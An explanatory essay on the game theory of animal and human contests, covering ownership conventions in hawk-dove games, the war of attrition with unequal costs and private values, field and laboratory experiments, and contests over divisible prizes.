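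The two rules can't coexist. When followers of opposite rules meet, half the time both leave at once and half the time both stay to M. Their average payoff is V/2 − M/2, or −1 in the example, so whichever rule is rarer dies out. The label argument thus explains why a population might settle contests by a convention and why the convention would last, but not why conventions in nature almost always favour owners. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, knew of only two species in which intruders systematically attack and residents retreat: a social spider and, in captivity, a fish called the goldeye.

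Maynard Smith and Parker showed that a difference in the resource's value to the two animals can influence which one wins. Suppose a territory is worth 12 to its owner and 8 to a challenger, and everyone in the population ignores these roles and draws a limit from an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. A rare animal that stays up to a limit of 12 as owner and leaves at once as challenger gains about 0.7 per contest on average. An animal with the opposite rule loses about 0.7. The opposite rule could still be stable if it were already common, but it couldn't spread in this population.

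Kokko and colleagues argue that respect for owners can evolve even if owners are no stronger than challengers and value the territory no more. In their model, owners breed until they die or lose their territory, while animals without territories ("floaters") either wait for a vacancy or challenge an owner. The value of a territory depends on how the whole population behaves. If floaters fight a lot, many die, which leaves more vacancies for the survivors and makes waiting a better option. Owners have no matching reason to give way, because a territory is worth more when there are fewer challengers.

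The model was run with 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risks and search speeds, each time starting from a population in which everybody fights. Floaters came to respect owners fully or partly in 592 cases, and everybody went on fighting in 398. The opposite rule, in which owners give way to floaters, evolved in only 10 cases, where owners' baseline death rate averaged 44 times that of floaters. But the opposite rule was stable wherever full respect for owners was stable.

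The label argument assumes that every animal is the owner half the time. But an animal that never gets a territory may never breed, so it gains nothing by respecting owners. Alan Grafen argued in 1987 that such animals have little to lose by fighting. A convention of respecting owners is therefore easier to sustain where every animal gets a turn as owner.

### Convention, strength or value

An owner might win for three reasons. Owners may be stronger, perhaps because strong animals are more likely to get and keep territories. They may value the place more, for instance because they have explored it and settled boundaries with their neighbours. Or both sides may follow a convention that the owner wins. Maynard Smith and Parker said they could give no example of a pure convention, because any real difference between two animals probably has some effect on strength or value. They argued only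 that ownership could settle contests even without such an effect.

In 1989, Maynard Smith accepted that owners sometimes value a resource more than challengers do, but thought this usually irrelevant because ownership would settle the contest anyway. That doesn't follow, because strength or value may settle contests in practice even if a convention would be enough in theory.

Experiments can separate the three by changing who is the owner.

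| Why owners win | Same two animals, roles swapped | Owner has held the place for longer | Both animals have held the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | new owner wins at once | no effect | long fight |
| Strength | stronger animal wins both times | no effect | stronger animal wins |
| Value | new owner wins once it values the place enough | owner wins more often | long fight if both value it highly |

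A long fight between two owners is weak evidence for a convention, because two owners who both value the place highly would fight for a long time anyway. The place may also give its holder an advantage in fighting, as a burrow does for an animal that can defend the entrance, and that advantage passes to whoever takes the place.

Counting who wins fights can mislead too. If challengers respect owners, most encounters end without a fight, and researchers may not record them. Kokko and colleagues cite a study of cichlid fish that excluded the 95% of cases in which the intruder simply retreated. But some of the animals that leave may never have wanted the territory.

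### Baboons

Maynard Smith's main example in 1974 was an experiment by the primatologist Hans Kummer on hamadryas baboons, whose males may fight over females. Kummer put a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes so that they could form a bond. A second male, who had been able to watch them, then entered the enclosure, but he avoided conflict and left the female to the first male. Kummer later reversed the two males' roles with a different female, and again the male who had been with her first kept her.

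Since each male gave way once, a lasting difference in strength can't explain both results, but a difference in the female's value to each male could. After 15 minutes with her, the first male may have had more to lose than the newcomer had to gain, or she may have come to prefer him. Maynard Smith called the order of arrival "completely irrelevant to the outcome of a fight", but the males didn't fight, so the experiment couldn't show this.

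### The speckled wood butterfly

The best-known test is Nick Davies's study of speckled wood butterflies, published in 1978. He told Hari Sridhar in an interview (Sridhar (2018), *Revisiting Davies 1978*) that he spent every day of July and August 1976 in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, and marked several hundred butterflies. Some males perched in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and waited for females, while others patrolled the canopy. When a second male flew into an occupied patch, the two spiralled upward for a few seconds, and then the owner returned to the patch.

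Davies caught owners and kept them in a net. Each time, a male from the canopy took over the patch, so the spiral flights had evidently been keeping rivals out. When Davies released the original owner, the newcomer always won, even if he had held the patch for only a few minutes and the original owner had held it for hours. As a control, Davies released other owners onto empty patches, and they quickly settled there again.

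Davies also managed to slip a second male into an occupied patch without the first one noticing, but only in five cases. When the two males eventually met, they fought much more intensely than usual, but Davies forgot to record who won.

This is almost exactly the pattern that a convention predicts, and theorists took it up at once. But later studies of the same species found a different pattern. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed males fighting over sunlit patches. Contests averaged 50 and 85 seconds in the first two days and became shorter later, while those Davies saw had lasted only seconds. Leimar and McNamara also cite field observations in which another male moved in while an owner was away, and the original owner usually won the patch back after a contest in the air.

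One objection was that the net had cooled the released males while the newcomers had been warming up in the sun. Davies doubted this because males in the canopy were in the sun too. Kemp and Wiklund (2004) ruled it out in *Residency effects in animal contests* with experiments on two populations. They rejected the convention as an explanation too, and argued that naturally more aggressive males accumulate as owners and that each win makes the next one more likely. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* supports part of this account. Among males with no experience of territorial contests, the more active ones were more likely to win, while age and body form made little difference.

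The value of a territory also affects who wins it. Leimar and McNamara describe an experiment in a large outdoor cage in which males that had recently met females near a territory persisted for longer and won more often. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, let virgin females choose between two males in an enclosure with a single sunlit patch. The owner of the patch got about twice as many matings as the other male, mainly because he often discovered females as they flew through the sunlight. Losing a contest could matter far less in Davies's wood, where patches became vacant so often that most of the males in the canopy eventually got one.

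Davies has since abandoned the convention as an explanation. He told Sridhar that he had been too quick to adopt it, and that intruders probably retreated because a patch wasn't worth a long fight when another would soon be free. This explains why the contests were short, but not why the newcomer always won. If neither male had much to gain, the released owner should sometimes have won back his patch. Handling may have made the released males less willing to fight. The control doesn't rule this out, because males settling on an empty patch didn't have to beat a rival. The original result remains partly unexplained, but the later evidence makes a pure convention unlikely for this species.

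Kokko and colleagues think biologists have been too quick to dismiss conventions in general, since a difference in strength between owners and intruders doesn't prove that only strength matters. In one run of their model, floaters challenged owners in about 40% of encounters when all animals were equally strong, and in about 23% when strength varied and decided fights. Strong animals had accumulated as owners in the second case, but most of the respect for ownership was already present when all animals were equally strong. But they accept that Kemp and Wiklund's butterflies show no sign of respect for ownership, because those males always started a contest immediately.

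### Ownership among people

People bring laws and habits of property into most disputes, so experimenters have tried to create contests in which no authority enforces ownership. DeScioli and Wilson (2011), in *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, built a virtual environment in which participants controlled avatars that could gather and fight over food, which participants could exchange for cash. The food was spread evenly in one condition and clustered in patches in the other.

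In the patchy condition, the avatar that reached a patch first was more likely to win it. In the even condition, where damaging fights were rare, arriving first gave no advantage. We would expect this difference if people use ownership to avoid fights, since a convention is of little use where there is little to fight over. But the result doesn't show that the convention was arbitrary, because someone already gathering food in a patch may also have valued it more or been better placed to defend it.

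Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, removed most of these differences by having 474 people, mostly students, play the hawk-dove game for 50 tokens. Two hawks lost 25 tokens each, a hawk took all 50 from a dove, and two doves got 15 each. Participants played 30 rounds in groups of six, with a new random pairing each round. The instructions never used the words "property" or "possession". Before each round, one player in the pair got either the tokens or a colour, in one of five ways:

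- The computer gave the tokens to one player at random.
- The player who did better at a tedious task with on-screen sliders got them.
- The player who first found and registered a hidden code got them.
- Neither player held the tokens, but the computer labelled one red and the other blue at random.
- Neither player held the tokens, but the winner of a code hunt got one colour and the loser got the other.

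A random colour didn't work as well as possession, although by the label argument it should have. Only one of the 15 groups with random colours showed a clear pattern of coordination. When one player held the tokens, holders played hawk more often than their rivals, and no group settled on the opposite convention. But possession wasn't essential, because a colour won in the hunt also worked, and it produced more coordination than tokens handed out at random. People seem to need a label that gives one side a recognisable claim, such as having earned something.

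Neither player in this game could fight better than the other, and 50 tokens bought the same amount for both, so the game is better evidence for a convention than any of the animal studies. It isn't conclusive, because people often value a thing more once they have it, and students have spent their whole lives among people who respect property.

Eswaran and Neary (2011), in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights*, suggest that this extra value may have evolved. In their model, natural selection favours a sense of ownership over things a person was first to possess or has produced, because it gives them an advantage when others try to take those things. Someone who values a thing more because it is theirs will put more effort into keeping it. If this is right, it is hard to separate the higher value people place on a resource from their respect for ownership, because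 one evolved to support the other.

### When both sides think they are the owner

Whichever label a population uses, both contestants must agree on which of them it applies to. Kummer's second male had been able to watch the first one with the female, so he had good reason to know he was the latecomer. Maynard Smith and Parker expected fights to escalate when contestants have imperfect information about their roles.

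Mistakes lead to large losses under the label rule. If two animals both see A, each stays to M, for an average payoff of V/2 − M, or −7 with the earlier numbers. If this happens in 10% of contests, followers of the rule average 3.8 instead of 5, which is still more than they would average in the random equilibrium.

The larger problem is that mistakes test the threat. An animal that sees A and finds its rival still there a moment later can infer that the rival also thinks it is the owner. The label no longer separates them, and leaving now, for a payoff of 0, is better than staying to 12, for an average of −7. Selection should therefore replace the fixed limit with a random one, as in any contest between equals. But a challenger that knows it came second can then stay too and lose nothing on average, so it has no reason to respect the owner. A difference in value would give it one. If the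 place is worth 12 to any animal that believes it is the owner, the limits of such animals average 12, and a challenger to whom it is worth only 8 loses on average by staying. A convention is therefore more likely to survive mistakes when owners value the place more than challengers do.

In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs gave two pairs of birds a claim to the same territory. He removed the resident pair, waited until another pair had moved in, and then released the original pair. Contests between the two pairs were longer and more likely to involve physical fighting than contests between residents and ordinary intruders. The longer the new pair had been there, the more likely it was to win. As that time increased, fights first became fiercer and then milder.

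This gradual change is expected if a territory becomes more valuable to its owners over time, but not if ownership settles contests purely by convention. A pair that is still learning its way around has little to lose by leaving, and fights should be fiercest when both pairs value the territory about equally. Davies had expected the same of his butterflies. He suggested that they differed because a patch of sunlight moves across the woodland floor during the day, so its owner never gets to know one place well.

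His experiments also show that "who came first" can mean two things. A released owner had held the patch first, but he gave way within seconds to a male he found there on his return. Males fought hard only in the five cases where both had been sitting in the same patch. Being in the patch now seemed to matter more than having held it earlier. Contestants can agree that the first owner should win and still fight if they disagree about which event counts as coming first. In disputes over traditional medicine, for example, a community may count from its first use of a plant and a company from the filing date of its patent.

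## Unequal contestants and private information

Rivals usually differ in more than who arrived first. Waiting may cost one side more than the other, or one side may want the prize more. In the war of attrition, the side with lower costs or more to gain is not certain to win. In one equilibrium, the side with higher costs wins more often.

### Known but unequal costs

Suppose two contestants compete for a prize worth 12 to each. Waiting costs the first 1 a minute and the second 3 a minute, and both know this. In a mixed equilibrium, as in the symmetric game, the expected gain from waiting another moment must equal its cost. For the first contestant to gain 1 a minute on average, the second must concede at a rate of 1/12 per minute. For the second to gain 3 a minute, the first must concede at a rate of 3/12, or 1/4, per minute. Each side's concession rate therefore depends on the other side's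 cost, not its own.

The fighter that loses less per minute of fighting concedes three times as fast as its rival, so it wins only one contest in four. Contests last 3 minutes on average, during which this fighter loses an average of 3 and its rival loses 9. The prize is worth 12, so their average winnings are also 3 and 9, and neither comes out ahead. Their combined losses equal, on average, the whole value of the prize.

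If the costlier side's cost rose from 3 to 6 a minute, it would win six contests in seven. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, calls this kind of prediction implausible. The disadvantaged side also wins more often when costs are equal but values differ. In an example from Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, the prize is worth 5 to one side and 10 to the other, and the side that values it at 5 wins two times in three. High costs don't make a contestant tougher here. They would make it leave unless it had a good chance of winning soon, so in equilibrium its rival must concede quickly.

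This is only one of many equilibria. In *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) worked out all the Nash equilibrium outcomes of such games, including those with unequal payoffs. Immediate concession by one side is always among them. If the contestant with lower costs is prepared to stay for more than 4 minutes, outlasting it would cost its rival more than the prize's value of 12, so the rival does best to leave at once. Equally, the contestant with lower costs does best to leave at once if its rival is prepared to stay for more than 12 minutes.

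There is also a continuum of equilibria in between. The side with higher costs can concede at the start with any probability p, after which both sides concede at the rates above. The side with lower costs then expects to gain 12p, and the other side expects to gain nothing. With p = 1/3, each side wins half the time. The two sides can't both have a chance of conceding at the start, because either would then gain by waiting a moment to see whether the other left. Neither side can plan to leave for certain at some later time, either. Its rival would never leave just before then, so the side planning to leave would do better to leave earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier time back to the start.

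In an animal population, the fully mixed equilibrium might not last. If both contestants can see whose costs are higher, they can use that difference to settle the contest, just as they can use ownership. A rule that the contestant with higher costs leaves at once could then spread, but so could the opposite rule.

### When each side knows only its own value

Contestants often don't know how much a rival wants the prize. An animal, for instance, knows how hungry it is but can only guess how hungry its rival is. In 1978, Bishop, Cannings and Maynard Smith studied a version of the game in which each contestant knows only its own value for the prize.

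Let v be the value of the prize to a contestant. The contestant knows v but only the distribution of its rival's value, where F(x) is the probability that the value is below x and f(x) is the density. Waiting costs 1 per unit of time, so the time a contestant waits equals its total cost. The aim is to find a persistence time T(v) that rises with v and is each contestant's best choice when its rival follows the same rule.

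A contestant to whom the prize is worth nothing leaves at once, so T(0) = 0. By time T(v), every rival with a value below v has left. Staying until rivals with values between v and v + dv have left as well costs T′(v) dv. The chance that the rival is one of them, given that it is still there, is f(v) dv/(1 − F(v)), and the gain is then v. At the best stopping point the cost equals the expected gain, so

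T′(v) = v f(v)/(1 − F(v)), and therefore T(v) = ∫₀ᵛ x f(x)/(1 − F(x)) dx.

If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then f(x) = 1 and F(x) = x, and the integral comes to

T(v) = −v − ln(1 − v).

| Value of the prize | Stays until it has spent | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 25% | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 75% | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 1.40 | 90% | 0.41 |
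| 0.99 | 3.62 | 99% | 0.49 |

Contestants with values above about 0.8 are prepared to spend more than the prize is worth to them. This is rational because past spending is lost whether they stay or leave. Take a contestant with a value of 0.9 that has already spent 0.9. Any rival still in the contest must have a value above 0.82, and such rivals now concede at a rate of 1/0.82, or about 1.22 per unit spent. Spending another 0.01 therefore gives a 1.2% chance of gaining 0.9, which is worth about 0.011. Waiting stays worthwhile until the rival's concession rate falls to 1/0.9, which happens when each side has spent 1.4. The contestant then leaves, because the 10% of rivals that would still remain all value the prize more than it does.

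Each contestant in this equilibrium has a definite limit rather than a random one, but the limit seems random to a rival that can't see how much the contestant values the prize. The contestant that values the prize more always wins. Contestants gain on average, whereas in the 1974 game their average gain is zero. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the winner's value averages 2/3 and the two sides together spend an average of 1/3, so the contest uses up half of the prize's average value to the winner.

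Levin shows that a contestant with value v spends, on average, what it would pay in a second-price auction, in which only the winner pays and the price is the runner-up's bid. Because losers also spend in a war of attrition, winners spend less on average than they would pay in the auction.

### Private values don't settle who wins

The equilibrium above assumes that both sides use the same rule. Nalebuff and Riley showed that if contestants can tell two classes of animal apart, for example by age, there is again a continuum of equilibria, even if the difference has no effect on costs or values.

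Suppose old and young birds compete for food, and the value of the food to each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If an old bird with value v₁ and a young bird with value v₂ leave at the same time, then at equilibrium

v₂/(1 − v₂) = k v₁/(1 − v₁),

where k can be any positive number. When k = 1, both classes use the rule in the table. When k = 4, an old bird with a value of 0.5 stays as long as a young bird with a value of 0.8, and both leave at 0.39. Under the symmetric rule the old bird would have left at 0.19 and the young one at 0.81. Old birds then win about 72% of contests, though they want the food no more than young birds do. With k = 1/4, young birds have the same advantage.

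Unequal treatment also reduces total waiting, from 0.33 to about 0.28 when k = 4. Old birds then have an average net gain of 0.29 and young birds 0.07, compared with 0.17 each under the symmetric rule. Together they are slightly better off, even though the food sometimes goes to the bird that wants it less.

Nalebuff and Riley suggest that such equilibria could explain pecking orders, including the occasional serious challenge from a lower-ranking animal. These challenges also keep the threat to stay from fading, as it can under the label rule, where it is never used. Because young birds with very high values stay late, an old bird that shortened its limit would lose contests it should have won. Any departure from the equilibrium limit strictly lowers a bird's payoff, except in the extreme case where one class always leaves at once. The threat is then never tested, and Nalebuff and Riley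 conclude that this case is not evolutionarily stable.

*Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) shows that the form of the continuum of equilibria depends on how common low values are. When values are spread evenly from 0 upward, the equilibria differ in how aggressive one side is relative to the other. If every value lies above some positive minimum, they can differ in how many contestants on one side concede immediately.

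### A small chance that a rival never quits

Economists who want a prediction from the model usually change it so that it has only one equilibrium, and then make the change very small. The most common change is to allow a small chance that a contestant never quits, either because it is stubborn or because it has a good reason to stay. In Fudenberg and Tirole's (1986) model of two firms in a declining market, a firm may have costs so low that it profits even while its competitor remains.

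In the contest with a known prize of 12 and costs of 1 and 3 a minute, suppose that each side has a 1% chance of being a type that never quits. An ordinary contestant quits once it is certain that its rival never will, so the time by which every ordinary contestant would have quit must be the same for both sides. At the concession rates found above, that time would be about 18 minutes for the lower-cost side and about 55 for the higher-cost side. The two times can match only if most of the higher-cost side's ordinary contestants quit at the start. By Levin's formula, the higher-cost side then quits at once about 95% of the time, or 99% if each side's chance of never quitting is 0.1%.

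This reverses the odd result of the mixed equilibrium, but only if the two sides are about equally likely to be stubborn. Suppose the higher-cost side has a 10% chance of being the kind that never quits, and the lower-cost side has a 0.01% chance. By the same formula, the lower-cost side then concedes at once 90% of the time. A reputation for stubbornness can therefore outweigh a threefold difference in cost, and such reputations are hard to measure. If the sides are alike in cost and stubbornness, neither concedes at the start, and ordinary contestants still expect to gain nothing.

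The method also works with private values. Nalebuff and Riley proposed it for their continuum of equilibria and found that only the symmetric equilibrium survives when both sides' values come from the same distribution. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) uses the same method before comparing contests in which the two sides have different information.

### Time limits and perceived weakness

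A time limit can also select one equilibrium. Hendricks and colleagues found that a continuum of mixed equilibria is most likely when the contest has no time limit or the two sides are alike. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, applied a time limit to contestants with private values. In his model, the prize is awarded at random if both sides are still there when time runs out.

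In Myatt's model, the contestants' values for the prize come from different distributions, which both sides know. One side can therefore look weaker even when it wants the prize more. Myatt proved that as the contest's time limit becomes very long, the side that looks weaker almost always leaves at once, whatever the prize is actually worth to it. The same happens if he replaces the time limit with a small chance that a contestant fails to quit, or makes the winner pay for a small part of the extra time it was prepared to wait.

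The result depends on very high values. Suppose the value each side places on the resource follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of 1 for the stronger side and 2/3 for the weaker. A value above 5 is about 12 times as likely on the stronger side, and a value above 10 is about 150 times as likely. Only a contestant with a very high value would carry out a threat to fight for a long time, so the threat is far more believable from the stronger side. The weaker side then gives way early, which makes the stronger side even more willing to keep fighting.

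A contestant's strength depends on the upper end of the distribution of its possible values, not the average. With bell-shaped distributions, the side whose value is more uncertain counts as stronger even if its average is lower. Myatt (2025) states in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, a later version of the work, that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make her stronger. A contestant can therefore gain by keeping its rival uncertain about its value.

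"Instant exit" holds only in the limit, though, and Myatt's calculations show that play can remain far from it. In the exponential example, a time limit of 10 is already long compared with the contestants' average values of 1 and 2/3. Yet a weaker contestant whose value is the median for its type, 0.46, still wins 15% of the time, against a 37% chance that it values the prize more than its rival does. Even with a time limit of 10,000, it has nearly a 3% chance of winning.

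Some unequal contests don't end at once, even in the limit. Suppose the stronger side's value is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the weaker side's between 0 and 1. Very high values are then no longer overwhelmingly likely to belong to one side. The weaker side leaves at once only if its value is below 1/3, and otherwise both sides fight.

These results make it harder to use the model to explain long contests, as economists had done. Alesina and Drazen (1991), for example, modelled two social groups that delay a budget reform, each hoping that the other will accept most of the new taxes. They assumed that the groups look alike at the start, but Myatt points out that real interest groups rarely do. He cites their remark that Conservative dominance in Britain after the First World War led to rapid stabilisation, on terms that suited Conservative voters. This single case fits his argument,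 but a dominant party might also have won quickly simply because it had the votes.

Myatt suggests that a weaker side may hold on because it hopes new information will make it look stronger. Gieczewski develops a related idea in which costs change instead of impressions.

### When costs change in public

In Gieczewski's model both sides always know each other's current costs, but these change unpredictably during the contest. A change that helps one side hurts the other. His example is two ride-sharing companies that cut prices to drive each other out of the market. Neither knows how market shares will move, or how much capital it can raise.

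The model has a single equilibrium, in which neither side randomises. Each side concedes when conditions become bad enough for it, and both prefer to fight on when conditions are between their two concession points. A side becomes more likely to win if its prize rises or its costs fall, unlike in the fully mixed equilibrium.

The result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that conditions do not tend to drift back towards the middle. The second is that a side gains from continuing the fight when conditions are favourable enough, as a firm might if its market share became so large that it made a profit during the price war. Each side then knows that its rival would hold on under some conditions, which rules out equilibria in which one side always gives way. Where the second assumption is implausible, as in a siege, Gieczewski gets much the same result by assuming that very bad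 conditions force a side to surrender.

To choose among the equilibria of the original game, he lets conditions change more and more slowly. The side with the higher cost relative to its prize then concedes immediately. With costs of 1 and 3, the side with a cost of 3 therefore leaves at once, as it does when both sides have the same tiny chance of never quitting.

Equally matched sides fight, but they lose less than in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose conditions change slowly, without drift, and start midway between the two surrender points. A contestant's expected payoff then rises with the square of its distance from its own surrender point. The payoff is zero at that point and equals the whole prize at the rival's, so halfway between them it is a quarter of the prize. With a prize of 12, each side wins 6 on average and loses 3 by fighting. Together they lose half the value of the prize,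 compared with all of it in the mixed equilibrium.

The saving comes from a signal that both sides can see. Gieczewski compares this to a game in which the contestants start with equal numbers of worthless tokens, and in each round a random draw moves one token from one side to the other. The first to run out of tokens surrenders. The contestants would do better still if the loser of the first round surrendered, which amounts to tossing a coin.

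Private information and changing costs are different explanations for long contests, and one could try to test which applies. If two firms fight because each is unsure of the other's costs, publishing both firms' accounts might end the price war. In Gieczewski's model, publishing them would change nothing, since both firms already know everything except the future. Very short contests are also the most common kind when concession rates are constant, but they are rare when costs change gradually, because conditions take time to reach either surrender point.

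Whether unequal rivals fight also depends on whether changing conditions affect both sides alike or help one at the other's expense. Gieczewski contrasts his model with that of Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, where changes help or hurt both sides together, as when a market grows or shrinks. In their equilibria, everyone knows in advance which side will quit first. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022), in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, argue that unequal firms can still fight in such a market. They construct an equilibrium in which one firm sometimes leaves, at random, whenever conditions fall to a certain point, while the other stays until conditions are even worse. The two firms' market values should then move in opposite directions during the fight. So Gieczewski's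 prediction of a single outcome depends on changes that help one side at the other's expense, which many real changes don't do.

### How people and firms behave

In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) tested the private-information version in a laboratory in Mannheim. Across 22 sessions, 282 people competed in pairs for a prize of 100 points, worth half a euro. In the main version, a clock ran on the screen and each person paid a fixed amount per second, within a range such as 2.2 to 4.4 points. Participants knew the range and their own cost, but not their opponent's. Whoever stopped the clock lost. Most played 24 rounds, usually six in a row with the same opponent.

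With this range, someone who pays 3.3 points per second should be prepared to stay for about 18 seconds, at a cost of about 61 points. People with higher costs did leave earlier, as the theory predicts. But in the sessions with this range, participants who played against the clock had limits about 18% below the equilibrium, and their contests used up about 21% less than predicted. As with the dung flies, the researchers saw only the loser's limit, so they had to estimate the winner's, which they knew was higher.

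The shortfall is surprising because people usually overspend in similar games. Hörisch and Kirchkamp list five earlier experiments on all-pay auctions, and in four of them bids were above the equilibrium. In their own all-pay auction sessions, bids were about 13% above it, though this could have been chance.

People who changed opponents every round behaved no differently from those who kept the same one, which suggests that repeated play wasn't leading opponents to go easy on each other. Participants didn't move towards the equilibrium with practice either. When they entered a limit in advance instead of watching a clock, which is strategically the same game, their limits were only about 8% too low, a difference that could be chance. Dislike of risk could explain lower limits, since staying in is riskier than leaving early, but it can't easily explain why the clock mattered. Hörisch and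 Kirchkamp say they don't know why it did. Watching the losses mount may make people leave sooner, which is the opposite of the common worry that people will keep spending because of what they've already lost.

Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2013) got results closer to the theory in *War of Attrition*, a laboratory experiment on market exit based on Fudenberg and Tirole's model. The less efficient firm usually left first, and exit times were close to those predicted. Both experiments support the prediction that the side with higher costs or less eagerness leaves sooner, but the predicted amount of fighting fits this experiment better than the other.

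Neither experiment tests instant exit, because in both the two sides looked alike at the start. Hörisch and Kirchkamp describe a closer test by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2004), in which groups of three waited for someone to volunteer for a costly task and everyone knew everyone else's costs. In the only equilibrium that survives backward reasoning, someone volunteers in the first round, but people waited substantially longer. This counts against instant exit as a description of behaviour, at least among people who are new to the game and may not expect others to reason so far ahead.

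Another series of experiments tested whether a cue unrelated to costs or the prize might settle the contest. In *Upper-body Strength and Conflict Resolution in Human Males*, men played an anonymous war of attrition for money, and some saw their opponent's silhouette. If people carry over a habit of deferring to stronger men, they should give up sooner when the silhouette is muscular. Three initial studies gave this idea some support, but PsyPost's *Being big and strong counts for little in non-physical conflicts, study says* concludes that strength made little difference. An equilibrium based on an irrelevant difference can exist without people using it, and the possession experiments in the previous section also found that people ignored most arbitrary labels.

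For real firms, costs are much harder to observe. Takahashi (2015), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, studied US cinemas in the early 1950s, when television was drawing away their audiences. A cinema that stayed open might gain the customers of a competitor that closed first. He adapted Fudenberg and Tirole's model to markets with several cinemas and used the timing of closures to estimate the cinemas' costs. He estimated that waiting for competitors to close delayed closures by nearly three years on average, and that uncertainty about competitors' costs accounted for only a small part of the delay. Because he assumed that the cinemas were playing a war of attrition, his estimates can't show that the model is right.

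## What changes when the prize can be divided

In the games so far, one side gets the whole prize. But two animals can feed on one carcass, and two firms can sell in one market. A prize is divisible if both sides can hold part of it, either during the contest or afterwards. A contestant may then gain something as well as lose something by staying, and rivals have an alternative to fighting until one concedes.

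### The whale carcass

*Application of the War of Attrition Game to the Analysis of Intellectual Property Disputes* (Chávez-Angeles and Sánchez-Medina, 2015) introduces the war of attrition with an example in which the prize can be divided. A dead whale lies on an Arctic beach, with more meat than one family of polar bears can eat. Whenever another family arrives, each family can fight or leave. The carcass is worth Q, and if both families fight, each gets half of it.

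| Payoff to a family that | if the other fights | if the other leaves |
|---|---|---|
| fights | Q/2 | Q |
| leaves | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the other family does, a family earns more by fighting than by leaving, so fighting is dominant. But two families that fight share the whole carcass and lose nothing, so "fighting" here just means staying to eat. In a war of attrition, players must lose something by staying. Here they don't, so neither family has any reason to leave. The game is close to hawk-dove in which fights cause no injury, except that the meat goes to waste if both families leave.

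The payoffs also don't quite fit the story. If there is more meat than one family can eat, neither family can get the full value of Q. Suppose the carcass holds 100 units of meat and a family can eat at most 70 before it rots. Driving the other family away raises the amount it eats from 50 to 70, a gain of only 20. If a family could eat no more than 50, it would gain nothing by driving the other away.

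Now suppose each family loses D if both fight, so each gets Q/2 − D. Chávez-Angeles and Sánchez-Medina use a similar version, with a separate D for each side, to model pirates and the entertainment industry. Fighting is still the better reply to a rival that leaves, but it is the better reply to a rival that fights only if D is less than Q/2, which is 50 when Q = 100.

| Cost to each side if both fight | What happens | Payoffs |
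|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | both fight | 10 and 10 |
| 40 and 60 | the side with a cost of 60 leaves | 100 and 0 |
| 60 and 60 | either side may leave, or both choose at random | 100 and 0, or 0 each on average |

A side can therefore gain much more by raising its rival's cost than by cutting its own. If both sides start with a cost of 40, a side that cuts its own cost to 20 gains 20. If that side instead raises its rival's cost to 60, the rival leaves and the remaining side gains 90.

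When both costs are above Q/2, the game works like hawk-dove with a costly injury, and game theorists call it chicken. If a rival fights with probability p, fighting earns

p(Q/2 − D) + (1 − p)Q = Q − p(Q/2 + D)

on average, and leaving earns 0. The two are equal when p = 2Q/(Q + 2D). If D = Q, each side fights with probability 2/3. Both then fight in four meetings out of nine, one side takes everything in another four, and in the remaining one both leave. Each side's average payoff is zero, as in the war of attrition.

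If the costs differ, each side's probability of fighting depends on its rival's cost. With Q = 100 and costs of 60 and 100, the side with the lower cost fights 67% of the time and the other side 91%. The side with the higher cost fights more often, which is the same odd pattern as in the war of attrition with known but unequal costs.

The game still leaves out time, since each side decides once and pays D in full if both fight.

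### Income during the contest

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100 to whichever of them has it alone. Fighting costs each firm 10 a month. If neither earns anything while they fight, each concedes at a rate of 10/100, or 0.1 a month, and the contest lasts 5 months on average.

If each firm also earns 6 a month from the customers it serves during the contest, its net cost falls to 4 a month, and a concession rate of 0.04 a month is enough to keep its rival in. The average contest then lasts 12.5 months. In general, with a cost c, an income r and a prize V, each side concedes at a rate of (c − r)/V and the contest lasts V/(2(c − r)) on average.

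The firms still make a combined net loss of 100 on average, now at 8 a month for 12.5 months. They spend 250 and get 150 of it back in sales. Counting only the spending would put the waste at two and a half times the value of the market. A subsidy to both firms would also leave them no better off on average, because they would fight for longer and use it up.

These results assume that the income doesn't come out of the prize. This is reasonable for a market, where this month's sales needn't reduce next month's, but a bear eating from a carcass leaves less to win. Suppose a carcass is worth 100, and each of two families eats 6 a minute while losing 10 a minute by fighting. After 5 minutes, 40 is left. Each family's concession rate is its net loss of 4 a minute divided by the value of the remaining meat, so it rises as the carcass shrinks.

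As before, each family's average payoff at the random equilibrium is zero, so the total the two families lose by fighting must equal, on average, the value of everything they eat. They eat 100 between them, during the contest or after it, and together they lose 20 a minute by fighting, so the contest lasts 5 minutes on average. The average would be the same if nobody ate until the contest was over, so sharing a carcass does not lengthen the contest on average, whereas sharing a market does.

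If r is greater than c, each side makes a profit while both stay, so nobody leaves. This is no longer a war of attrition as Hendricks and colleagues define it, because they require the return from conceding to fall with time. Here it rises, since a firm that leaves a month later has earned another month's profit. Gieczewski gives the example of a firm facing a boycott, which can become free publicity and raise the firm's profits if public opinion turns against the activists.

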